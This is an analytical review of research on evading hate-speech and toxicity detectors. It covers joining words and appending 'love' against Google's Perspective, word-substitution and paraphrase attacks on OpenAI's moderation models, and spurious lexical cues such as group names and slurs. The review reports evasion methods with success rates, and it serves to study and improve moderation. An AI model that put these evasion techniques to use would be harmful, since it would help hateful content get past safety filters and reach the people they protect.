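Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the combined attack on Google's Perspective, using the same nine insulting sentences as Pajola's test of deleted spaces. The sentences come from Hosseini and colleagues (2017), who had lowered Perspective's scores by adding typos, punctuation and spaces by hand. The table compares these edits with deleted spaces alone and with the combined attack. Perspective labelled comments that scored below 0.40 "unlikely to be considered toxic".

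| Version of the nine sentences | Lowest score | Highest score | Sentences below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Edits by hand, as reported in 2017 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 9 |
| The same edits, tested again in 2018 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Spaces deleted | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Spaces deleted and "love" added | 0.15 | 0.37 | 9 |

The benefit of combining the edits is clearer in this small test than in the results for the seven research models. Joining words alone left most of the nine sentences with Perspective scores near the middle of the scale, which indicate uncertainty. Adding "love" brought all nine scores into the range classified as harmless.

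Eight of the nine final scores were either 0.35 or 0.37, although the sentences ranged from a four-word remark to a two-sentence comment on climate change. Like the repeated 0.51 for the joined sentences, this suggests that Perspective's scores depended on little more than an unknown token and "love", though the ninth score, 0.15, does not fit this explanation.

Nine successes prove that the attack could work on a major commercial system in 2018, but they are little evidence of how often it would. Hosseini and colleagues picked the sentences for their own demonstration, and even with a random sample of toxic comments, nine out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. The sentences are also mostly political insults, such as calling a candidate's voters idiots, so they test the detection of toxicity rather than hate speech in the narrower sense.

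The result also depends on the threshold. A website that flagged every comment above 0.30 would still have caught eight of the nine. That threshold could be impractical if Perspective also scored harmless joined text, such as "Iloveyou love", above 0.30, which the study did not test.

Press coverage went further than this evidence. Aalto University's *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for ‘love’*, a press release from the researchers' own university, says that removing spaces "or" adding words like "love" can fool Perspective. The paper tested only the two together on Perspective, and Pajola's scores for joining alone were much less impressive. The release's example, "Ihateyou love", is not one of the nine sentences. The Next Web's *Google’s AI to detect toxic comments can be easily fooled with ‘love’* (2018) lists typos among the edits that fool Perspective, but the paper found that the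 earlier typo edits mostly no longer worked. Pacific Standard's *‘Hate Is Way More Interesting Than That’* concludes that "anyone can trick hate speech detectors". That is fair for the word-based research models, but the character models still caught a good share of the altered comments, and Perspective was the only commercial detector in the study.

### The end of Perspective

Researchers can repeat the 2018 test on Perspective only until December 31, 2026, after which the service closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, says advances in AI have reduced the demand for a separate tool of this kind.

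The closure affects a lot of research. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They also report that Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions or publishing a full list of changes. In one case, researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, and 49% fewer were labelled toxic.

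The 2018 scores probably come from a version of Perspective that has been out of use for years. The hand-made edits of 2017 had already lost most of their effect by 2018, and in 2020 Perspective classified most of HateCheck's examples with joined words correctly. In 2022, Lees and colleagues at Google presented a new generation of Perspective based on character-level transformers. Such a model does not reduce a joined message to one unknown token, so the main reason for combining the edits no longer applies to it.

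Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check old results and compare new detectors with Perspective, but they would need the model itself to see how Perspective would have scored a newly altered message.

Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service and names no successor. Hartmann and colleagues discuss several alternatives:

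- Detoxify is a free, open model trained on data that Jigsaw released. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts content into thirteen fixed categories. Like Perspective, it is a closed system that its owner can change.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that anyone can download and run. The operator writes the definition of forbidden content into the prompt, so two sites can use the same model with different rules.

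Some websites are skipping specialised detectors. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users who ask what will replace Perspective are told to use a general language model with automated rules.

Detoxify, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma all use subword tokenizers, so they can extract more information from a joined message than the word-based models of 2018 could. This does not settle whether adding "love" would still change their classification.

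### Stronger attacks on newer detectors

More recent evidence on commercial detectors comes from attacks that search for the most effective edit. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups and labelled the results by hand. They then picked 120 hateful texts that three detectors had all caught: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an open model trained on tweets.

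Most of their attacks begin by removing or replacing one word at a time to find which words most affect the detector's score. A program then misspells those words or swaps them for similar ones until the detector no longer flags the text. A simpler attack asks a language model to paraphrase the whole text. None of the attacks joins words or appends benign ones.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. OpenAI had since replaced its moderation model, so the researchers could compare the old and new versions on the same 120 texts. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked texts that the detector no longer flagged.

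| Attack | Perspective (2025 study) | OpenAI's older model (2025 study) | OpenAI's newer model (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos (DeepWordBug) | 0.782 | 0.728 | 0.711 |
| Typos and synonyms (TextBugger) | 0.849 | 0.833 | 0.772 |
| Synonyms (PWWS) | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.860 |
| Similar words that fit the context (TextFooler) | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.991 |
| TextFooler, leaving the names of groups unchanged | 0.852 | 0.955 | 0.825 |
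| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.920 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that the newer model is slightly more robust and put the improvement at about 0.05, but that figure averages the absolute differences. TextFooler did slightly better against the newer model, and counting that difference as negative brings the average improvement closer to 0.04. About half of that improvement comes from the version of TextFooler that doesn't change group names. Several of the other differences are only two or three texts.

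The choice of texts affects the results about as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's older model did not flag six of the original 120 texts even when they were unaltered, because Shen and colleagues had used a lower threshold to select the texts than to judge the attacks. On a new random sample from the same collection, the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's model and TweetHate was 0.06 lower on average. Depending on the method, 67% to 92% of the attacks still worked against OpenAI's newer model.

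These rates are weak evidence of how well "Ihateyou love" would work today, because the attacks that produced them have a large advantage over it. Against Perspective, TextFooler needed an average of 329 queries per text and changed about 12% of the words. The combined attack uses no queries and makes the same edit to every message. An attacker who can adjust each word to the detector's responses should succeed more often than one who always adds "love". The two studies do show that current detectors can still depend heavily on a few words, and benign words exploit the same weakness.

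Some of the successes may also not be evasion, because a program that replaces words automatically can change the group that a text attacks or remove the hatred, and the detector is then right to let the text through. Becker and colleagues checked ten successful texts for each attack by hand. Against OpenAI's newer model, eight of the ten texts with typos were still as hateful as the originals, compared with seven of ten from the unrestricted TextFooler and all ten when TextFooler had to leave the names of groups unchanged. Appending "love" to a joined message partly avoids this problem, since every word of the original is still there, in order, for a reader who puts the spaces back.

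## What makes a lexical cue spurious

Adding "love" to a hateful message evades detection when the classifier counts the word as evidence against hate. Researchers often call such a word a spurious cue, meaning that its link with a class in the training data exists for the wrong reason or fails in situations where the task needs it to hold. The term covers several faults. The link may be only an artifact of data collection. It may be real but partial, so that the word makes the class more likely without determining it. Or the word may be good evidence that the model weights incorrectly.

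### The unknown token as an artifact

The clearest artifact is the unknown token, which the CNN+GRU trained on T3 treated as a sign of ordinary text. When Gröndahl and colleagues tested the model on offensive but harmless tweets, it did well only because many of the words in those tweets were missing from its vocabulary.

Whether a word is unknown depends on the 2,435 tweets in T3, not on the word's meaning. Training the same network on a larger collection would have given many of these words their own embeddings and removed the cue. The model would also treat an unknown insult as a sign that the text is harmless. An artifact can therefore raise the score on one test and cause failures on another, and the score alone doesn't show which is happening.

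### "Love" as a partial cue

"Love" is a different case, because people probably write it less often in hateful messages than in others, regardless of who collects the data. Gröndahl and colleagues did not count how often it occurred in each class, but if the link is real, a classifier should lower its estimate that a post is hateful when the post contains "love" and nothing else is known about it.

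The error occurs when the rest of the message already shows whether it is hateful. In the naive Bayes example, "love" occurs in 7.4% of ordinary texts and 1% of hateful ones, so its presence divides the odds of hate by 7.4. Now suppose that 1,000 posts contain "I hate you" and 900 of them are hateful (again, the numbers are invented). If 5% of the posts in each group also contain "love", that gives 45 hateful posts and 5 ordinary ones. The share of hateful posts is still 90%, so "love" should not change the estimate. Naive Bayes still applies the word's average effect, dividing the odds of 9 to 1 by 7.4, and the probability falls to 55%.

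Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such cases with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity starts from texts that contain the word and have the label in question. It is the chance that the correct label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it.
- The probability of sufficiency starts from texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the chance that adding the word would produce the label in question.

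A word's spuriousness can be defined as one minus its probability of sufficiency. For "love" and the ordinary label, sufficiency is close to zero, because "I hate you love" is still hateful. Necessity is higher, since replacing "love" in "I love you" can produce "I hate you". For the unknown token, sufficiency and necessity should both be close to zero.

The choice of repair depends on the kind of feature. Joshi and colleagues want a model to ignore features that are neither necessary nor sufficient, but to keep using necessary ones in combination with their context. They admit their definition of spurious is strict, because context can change the effect of almost any word, which would make every word spurious to some degree.

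### Curse words and slurs

A curse word can make a harmless sentence look toxic, which is the opposite of the effect "love" has. Gröndahl and colleagues added a common curse word to five harmless sentences and compared Perspective's toxicity scores.

| Sentence | Original score | Score with the curse word |
|---|---|---|
| "You are great" | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| "I love you" | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| "I am so tired" | 0.06 | 0.85 |
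| "Food is amazing" | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| "Oh damn!" (the curse word replaces "damn") | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Perspective defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Swearing is sound evidence of toxicity, but few people would leave because someone used a curse word while calling them great. The model either gives swearing too much weight or fails to adjust that weight to the context. Five hand-picked sentences show that this error could occur, but not how often it did.

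HateCheck includes 100 harmless sentences with profanity. The BERT models trained on Davidson's and Founta's tweets classified 99% and 100% of them correctly, and Perspective classified 98% correctly. Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's score for attacks on a person's identity, not its toxicity score, so the result does not show that Google had stopped profanity from raising the toxicity score. The BERT models probably did well because the researchers had merged the many offensive or abusive tweets in both datasets into the non-hateful class, so the models could learn that swearing occurs in both hateful and non-hateful tweets.

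Slurs were much harder. HateCheck has 81 sentences in which speakers use a reclaimed slur without hostility. The two BERT models and Perspective wrongly flagged 60%, 67% and 72% of them. Each flagged no larger a share of the hateful sentences with slurs. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different mixes of slurs, but the results for individual slurs also suggest that the models relied on the word itself. The model trained on Davidson's tweets got all 47 sentences with three of the reclaimed slurs wrong and 32 of the 34 sentences with the other two right, so its answer depended almost entirely on which slur the sentence contained.

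### Names of groups

The name of a group can have the same effect as a slur, even though the word itself is neutral. The table shows the percentage of HateCheck statements that each model flagged.

| Statements that name a group | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, such as "I hate" the group | 140 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Neutral, such as "I live with two" of them | 126 | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 |
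| Positive, such as "I love" the group | 189 | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 |
| Negated hate, such as "No" member "deserves to die" | 133 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 |

The model trained on Davidson's tweets flagged neutral and positive statements about a group almost as often as hateful ones. The word "love" evidently did not outweigh the group's name, although some of the positive statements use other praise, such as saying that the group is great. Perspective did well on neutral statements but flagged nearly half of the positive ones. All three models flagged most of the sentences that negate a hateful phrase.

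Accuracy also depended on which group a sentence named. On sentences that differ only in the group they mention, the model trained on Davidson's tweets correctly classified 35% of cases about women and 69% to 74% of cases about each of the other six groups. Such differences persisted in Wang and Song's 2026 tests, where Hy4 missed statements about women.

A good model should not ignore group names, because hate speech by definition attacks a group. Replacing "women" with "turnips" in "I hate women" changes the correct label. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, a group's name is often necessary for the hateful label but never sufficient. This makes it unclear why TextFooler succeeded less often against OpenAI's newer model when it had to leave group names unchanged. The detector may have relied too heavily on the names, or changing them may have removed the hate.

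### How data collection creates cues

Hate speech is rare, so researchers seldom collect it by sampling posts at random. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Dataset builders therefore search for words or topics that tend to attract abuse, and their choice of search terms affects which posts the dataset contains.

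Wiegand and colleagues found the clearest case in Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the dataset (T2) used to train two of the 2018 models. Many of these tweets discuss whether women are suited to commentating on football. The words "announcer", "commentator", "football" and "sport" occur almost exclusively in the abusive ones.

To see what a model learns from this, Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 new, randomly sampled tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. They then removed 25 topic words that they judged unrelated to abuse and retrained the classifier. Its macro F1 on the original dataset fell from 0.805 to 0.747. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.763. These drops are a minimum estimate of the bias, because they looked for topic words only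 among the 100 words most strongly linked to abuse.

A few prolific authors can have a similar effect. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in this dataset, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can score well by learning the style and topics of these three accounts, which is of little use for classifying anyone else's posts.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show this with a simple model. Suppose a word is equally common in hateful and ordinary posts, but the collector discards each ordinary post that contains it with probability r and draws another. For every hateful post with the word, 1 − r ordinary ones remain, so the hateful share is:

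P(hateful | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share rises from 50% to 67% if r is 0.5, and to 91% if r is 0.9. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the wrong share more precise. No collector works exactly like this, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, but searching for hateful contexts has much the same result.

Imbalance between the classes adds to the problem. T3 has only 414 hateful tweets, so many words will occur in just one or two of them and may look like signs of hate by chance. Individual words can also be unevenly distributed between the classes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) used Wikipedia comments and artificial test sentences to show that a toxicity classifier can become unfair to groups whose names appear mostly in toxic training comments. One fix is to add harmless comments that contain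 the same names.

Spurious cues also have causes other than searching by topic. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, pointed out that Wiegand and colleagues had compared datasets that differed in both source and sampling method. Razo and Kübler therefore applied random and topic-based sampling to the same collections. F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 with random subsets and 0.52 with topic-based subsets on Wikipedia comments, and 0.34 and 0.29 on comments from the platform Civil Comments. The source made a larger difference than the sampling, but both collections had few topical biases, so the test may understate the effect of a narrow search. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) also notes that models rely too much on group names even when dataset builders did not use keywords.

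### Measuring the link between a word and a class

Researchers commonly look for suspicious words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, class) = log₂ [P(word, class) / (P(word) × P(class))] = log₂ [P(class | word) / P(class)]

A value of 0 means the word carries no information about the class, and each extra point doubles the probability of the class when the word is present.

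In an older dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, for example, 14.3% of the 3,438 posts are abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. If each mention is in a different post, about 205 of the posts containing the word are abusive, compared with the 37 expected if the word and the label were independent. The PMI is log₂ (0.80 / 0.143) = log₂ 5.6, or about 2.5. A word that occurs only in abusive posts would have a PMI of log₂ (1 / 0.143), or 2.8, the highest possible in this dataset.

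A word that occurs once, in an abusive post, also gets 2.8 and so ranks above the 256 mentions. Analysts usually deal with this by ignoring words below some arbitrary frequency. Gardner and colleagues use a significance test instead, which takes the number of occurrences n into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of the class among texts with the word, and p₀ is the share expected if the two were unrelated. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to an equal share for each class, but the overall share of 14.3% suits an unbalanced dataset better. With that share, the 256 mentions give a z of about 30 and the single occurrence gives 2.4. For their own data, Gardner and colleagues had to correct for testing 28,000 words at once. With the same correction here, only z values above about 5 would count as significant.

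A reader cannot tell from either number whether a link is spurious. In Founta's tweets, which come close to a random sample, the words with the highest PMI for abuse are nearly all insults and curse words. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the top words are "commentator", "comedian" and "football". PMI is calculated the same way for both lists, so a person has to notice that only the second looks wrong.

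Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, combined both steps. They calculated PMI on posts from four platforms (Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront) and averaged the rescaled scores, which helps expose artifacts of a single collection. "RT", which marks a retweet, was the third strongest sign of hate on Twitter but dropped out of the top ten in the average.

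Two specialist annotators then judged the 200 highest-ranked tokens. They treated "hate", "stupid" and "kill" as authentic signs of hate speech, and "women", "muslims", "people" and "country" as spurious ones. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.69 before they discussed their differences and 0.83 afterwards.

### Removing the cues

If group names were only artifacts, deleting them should not make a detector less accurate. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), using posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They picked the 25 group words that a logistic regression had linked most strongly to hate. To count false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained these words and assumed none was hateful.

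They compared deleting the 25 words with penalizing their importance during training. They estimated a word's importance by masking it and averaging the change in the model's score while a language model varied the neighbouring words. The penalty keeps the importance of the 25 words close to zero but leaves them in the text.

| BERT model | F1 on Gab posts | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.679 | 22.2% |
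| Group words deleted | 0.634 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty | 0.695 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty | 0.667 | 9.9% |

Deleting the words halved the false alarms but also made the model worse at finding hate speech, mostly because its recall fell from 0.67 to 0.60. One would expect this drop if the names are necessary evidence. The strong penalty removed as many false alarms while harming detection less, probably because it restricts only a name's average effect and still lets the model use the name in combination with other words. The results varied considerably across the ten training runs, so the apparent gain in F1 from the weak penalty may be due to chance.

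Ramponi and Tonelli replaced spurious group names in the training data with a single placeholder. They trained BERT on each of the four platforms and tested it on the other three, giving twelve combinations. False alarms on harmless posts that mention a group fell in all twelve, but macro F1 fell in eleven. For the model trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, the false alarm rate fell from 40% to 12%, and macro F1 from 0.68 to 0.63.

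They suggest that the lower scores reflect the real performance of a fairer model. But masking a name also hides who the target is, so the scores may have dropped partly because the model lost information that a good classifier needs. Masking the other spurious words, such as "people", raised macro F1 in only five of the twelve combinations. Either those words did little harm, or the models learned other shortcuts.

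### Should any single word predict a label?

Gardner and colleagues take a much stricter view of spurious cues. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. Each label should be equally likely whichever word the text contains.

Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is more common in positive reviews, but it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. The correlation reflects how people write reviews, and a model that exploits it does not thereby show that it can combine words into a meaning. By this standard, relying on "love" is always an error, even when the correlation is real. A proper test of a hate speech classifier would contain "love" equally often in hateful and ordinary texts.

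Gardner and colleagues also show that weak correlations affect models. They used a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When they gave a trained model single words without context, words strongly correlated with a label raised that label's probability by an average of 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly correlated words did. On a dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference was 2 points. They caution that a model may treat a lone word differently from the same word in a sentence.

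Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard treats very different correlations alike. Suppose most reviewers like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with praise. The correlation with "pizza" is the one likely to fail elsewhere, because another group of reviewers might dislike pizza but hardly any would use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

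Eisenstein also shows that a word can strongly affect the label without correlating with it. His example has four equally common reviews: "it was great", "it wasn't great", "it was disappointing" and "it wasn't disappointing". Half of the reviews containing any given one of the words "great", "disappointing", "was" or "wasn't" are positive, so no single word predicts the label, but changing any one of them to its opposite reverses the label. The correlations vanish only when the frequencies balance exactly, which almost never happens in real text. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

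Joshi and colleagues add that a model should depend on words such as "not", because the correct label depends on them. A model goes wrong when it treats such a word as decisive and ignores what the word modifies.

These objections explain convincingly which cues are harmful, but Gardner and colleagues were mainly describing how to test understanding, and they accept that exploiting "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. Relying on "love" can likewise improve accuracy as long as people write as they did in the training data. An attacker chooses words to break that pattern, so a classifier under attack faces conditions closer to those Gardner and colleagues demand.

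People often try to improve datasets with small edits that change the label, such as turning "I hate you" into "I love you". If every edit changes the label, the edited words become reliable cues themselves. Gardner and colleagues derive, under simplified assumptions, that edits should change the label about half of the time. Most of the correlations disappeared in a set of yes-or-no questions whose edits came close to this rate. Film reviews whose edits always reversed the verdict showed no visible improvement. For hate speech, this suggests adding both hateful and harmless texts that contain "love".

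### From a successful attack to its cause

An attack shows that an edit changed a classifier's answer, but the classifier may not have learned anything spurious. One way to tell is to imagine a classifier that understands English perfectly but looks up words in the same fixed vocabulary as the 2018 models. It would still flag "I hate you love" because it would know that "love" changes nothing there. But it would receive "Ihateyou" as a single unknown token and could only guess.

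Gröndahl and colleagues suspected that the word-based models had learned little more than n-grams. The models' failure on joined text is weak evidence for this, because a model that had learned far more about language would have failed too.

The character models' failure is more informative because it points to their reliance on n-grams at the edges of words. That reliance was not spurious, since these n-grams help distinguish the word "hate" from the same letters inside "whatever". The attacker removed a valid cue, so the failure shows a weakness in the models but not a false association between the cue and hate speech.

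Added words leave all the original evidence in place, so a changed answer shows that the classifier is too sensitive to them, but not why. The words may carry benign weights, they may dilute the hateful part, or a post that ends in 30 random words may be unlike anything in the training data. Gröndahl and colleagues' two word lists only partly separate these explanations. Words from the non-hateful class hurt the LSTM more than common English words did, so links with the class evidently contributed, but the character models did about equally badly with both lists. Adding an equal number of words with a PMI near zero would have given a better estimate of how much of the effect came from dilution.

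The size of the drop in accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on a cue. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs, both designed to test whether it assumed that sentences with the same words have the same meaning. It got 56% right on one set and 94% on the other. The harder set also required grammar that was rare in the training data, so some of the errors probably did not come from this assumption.

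Even when an attack clearly works because the detector treats a word as evidence that a post is benign, the attack cannot establish whether that link comes from the language or from how the data was collected. Finding out for "love" would require counting the word in hateful and ordinary posts from several independent collections, as Ramponi and Tonelli did for signs of hate. Better data should remove the link if it is an artifact, but a real link will return with every new sample of ordinary posts, so the model has to learn when to disregard it.

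## Can added words make a hateful message harmless?

A classifier that learns when to disregard "love" still weighs benign words against hateful ones. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that this weighing is itself the mistake, because a detector should respond only to signs of hate. On their view, sorting texts into hateful and ordinary is the wrong way to set up the task. The argument has three premises:

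- Adding hateful material to an ordinary text makes the text hateful.
- Adding benign material to a hateful text does not make it ordinary.
- Classifiers go by prevalence (which class the text resembles more on the whole), but hate speech is a matter of presence (whether the text contains anything hateful).

The paper makes a weaker and a stronger claim about adding benign material to a hateful text. When describing the attack, it says that such additions "may not" change the text's status, but in the conclusion it says that they should not. The weaker claim is plainly true, but only the stronger one would justify a detector that ignores benign words altogether.

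### Quotation, denouncement and negation

Adding benign words to a hostile message can make it harmless. "It was cruel of him to say 'I hate you'" adds only harmless words to "I hate you", yet it is not hostile to anyone it addresses. "I hate you having to wait in the rain" is even friendly, because the added words change what the writer hates. These examples also count against the claim that adding hateful material to an ordinary message makes it hateful, since the sentence about cruelty could equally be described as an ordinary remark with a hostile one added.

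Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes "I hate you" to a neighbour uses the words, and a neighbour who tells a friend what the message said mentions them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, point out that people who answer hateful posts often have to mention the hateful words. They compared 1,826 hateful or misleading statements with replies and found that the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. In informal writing, people often leave out the quotation marks that would signal a mention.

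HateCheck tests this problem because several people Röttger and colleagues interviewed had raised it. One said that moderation systems flag posts that quote someone to call them out. The table gives the percentage of cases each model classified correctly.

| Test | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncement that quotes hate | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
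| Denouncement that refers to hate | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
| Harmless: a negated hateful statement | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hateful: a negated positive statement | 140 | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 |

Random guessing would have worked better on all three kinds of harmless text. SiftNinja got 79% to 96% right, but only because it flagged almost nothing.

The hateful negations are a problem for the argument from the other direction. Saying that a group's lives matter is benign, and so is the word "not", but together they can make a hateful statement in which no single part is hateful. Perspective flagged 96% of these statements and also 96% of the harmless negations, so its decisions hardly depended on how the negation changed the meaning.

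Later models do better. Gligorić and colleagues tested several on hateful statements and on replies written by experts in counter-speech. Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 21% of the replies, and GPT-4 flagged 9%, with margins of error of 5 to 8 points. Perspective flagged far more of HateCheck's quoted denouncements (84%), probably because they quote a complete hateful statement, while the experts repeated a few words. However, Perspective also missed 33% of the hateful statements, and GPT-4 missed 20%.

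They also asked the language models directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. Across replies to hate and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for use and 5% of those it had recognised as mention. Some replies may be harder to judge on both questions, so this comparison alone does not show that one error causes the other. Prompts that explained the distinction also reduced the errors, which is better evidence that it does.

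By September 2026, the weakest of the four language models that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, classified 84% of the quoted denouncements correctly. In the 27 cases it got wrong, its explanations mentioned the quotation but still counted the quoted words as hate, so it recognised the quotation but applied the wrong rule. All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases, but 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck does not protect. Quotation and negation are evidently no longer a weakness that all such models share.

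### Comments and bystanders

The word "love" in "I hate you love" does not mark the hostile words as reported speech, reject them or change their target, and a reader who notices it can skip it. The same is true of 30 random words added to the end of a post.

This suggests the narrower claim that adding benign words to a hateful message leaves it hateful unless they change what the writer is asserting or doing with the hateful words. If so, a classifier makes a mistake when adding "love" gets a hateful message through. But it doesn't follow that a detector should ignore benign words, because they are sometimes the only sign that a text is a quotation or a denial.

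Disavowing a hateful phrase does not always make the message harmless. Someone could send a stranger "I would never say 'I hate you'" fifty times, and the stranger would understand it as hostile. A detector that takes disavowals into account can therefore miss hateful messages when the disavowal is insincere. Ignoring disavowals avoids this risk, but the detector then also flags messages in which they are sincere.

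### Sums, averages and maximums

Whether a classifier judges a text by the proportion of it that is hateful depends on how it combines evidence from different parts of the text. In an invented example, a model gives one hateful token a score of 3 and each of n added tokens a score of −0.1. The scores sum to 3 − 0.1n, and their mean is (3 − 0.1n) / (n + 1).

| Added tokens | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
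|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 0.29 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| 50 | −2.0 | −0.04 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, a model that uses the mean misses the message after 8 added tokens, and one that uses the sum misses it after 28. A model that uses the maximum never misses it.

All three are classifiers, since each compares a score with a threshold and assigns a class. Gröndahl and colleagues wrote that enough material typical of one class can force any text classification system to predict that class. This holds for the sum and the mean but not for the maximum. Their argument therefore applies only to certain ways of scoring a text, and a developer can avoid the problem without giving up classification.

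Transformers are harder to place. Their attention mechanism takes a weighted average over the tokens, in which token i has the weight

e^(aᵢ) / (e^(a₁) + e^(a₂) + … + e^(aₙ))

and aᵢ is a relevance score that the network computes from the text. If every token is equally relevant, this is the plain mean. If the hateful token has a relevance of 5 and the others have 0, the average is still 2.84 after 8 added tokens and 2.22 after 50, and it takes about 1,000 to bring it down to 0.30. Attention can thus come close to a maximum or to a mean, depending on what the network has learned. But a single added token with a relevance of 5 and a score of −3 would bring the average to zero at once.

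A real transformer computes many such averages in every layer, with other operations in between, so no single average decides the result. Each token's representation also depends on the words around it. An added word could therefore lower the score of "hate" itself, and taking the maximum at the end would not prevent this. This dependence also allows a transformer to learn to distinguish quotations from attacks.

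The available results suggest that the early BERT classifiers did not simply average the hateful and harmless words in a message. Repeating harmless phrases reduced BERT's recall by less than a tenth in tests by Kurita and colleagues. In HateCheck, the two BERT models wrongly flagged 67% and 73% of the denouncements that quote hate, even though harmless words surround the quotation. On those texts, they behaved more as if any hateful wording were enough to flag a message. This evidence is indirect because denouncements also contain words such as "hurtful", which may not count as benign.

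Taking a maximum inside a network does not guarantee much either, because the maximum has to apply to the evidence of hate itself. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* tested MalConv, a neural network that detects malicious software from a program's bytes. MalConv keeps only the highest value of each learned feature across the whole file, yet appending bytes chosen to look benign got 95.4% of the malicious files past it. The signs of malice were still there, but the appended bytes had raised other features, which the final layer could count as evidence of a harmless file.

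### Keyword lists

The simplest way to detect the presence of hate speech is to flag every text that contains a word from a list. Adding words to the text cannot undo a match, so Gröndahl and colleagues suggest returning to such lists, although they note that lists alone perform worse than n-grams.

The tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected all matched a lexicon of hate speech, but only about 6% were labelled hate speech. A detector that flagged every match would therefore have a precision of about 0.06 on this collection, compared with 0.44 for Davidson and colleagues' classifier. A shorter list of the most hateful terms would raise precision but miss more hate speech.

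Lists also miss hate that uses none of the listed words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found a milder form of both problems. The services often relied on the names of groups and wrongly flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. They also let through too much hate that used coded language without naming a group.

Deleting spaces can get a message past a filter that matches whole words against a list, since "Ihateyou" is not on the list. A filter that searches inside longer strings would find "hate" there, but also in "whatever".

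### Scoring each part separately

A less crude design splits the text into parts, scores each one with an ordinary classifier and flags the text if any part exceeds the threshold. For example, the toy classifier gives "I hate you. I love warm sunny days." a score of −0.2 as a whole and lets it through. When it scores the sentences separately, the first gets 2.4 and the second −3.6, so the first sentence's score gets the message flagged.

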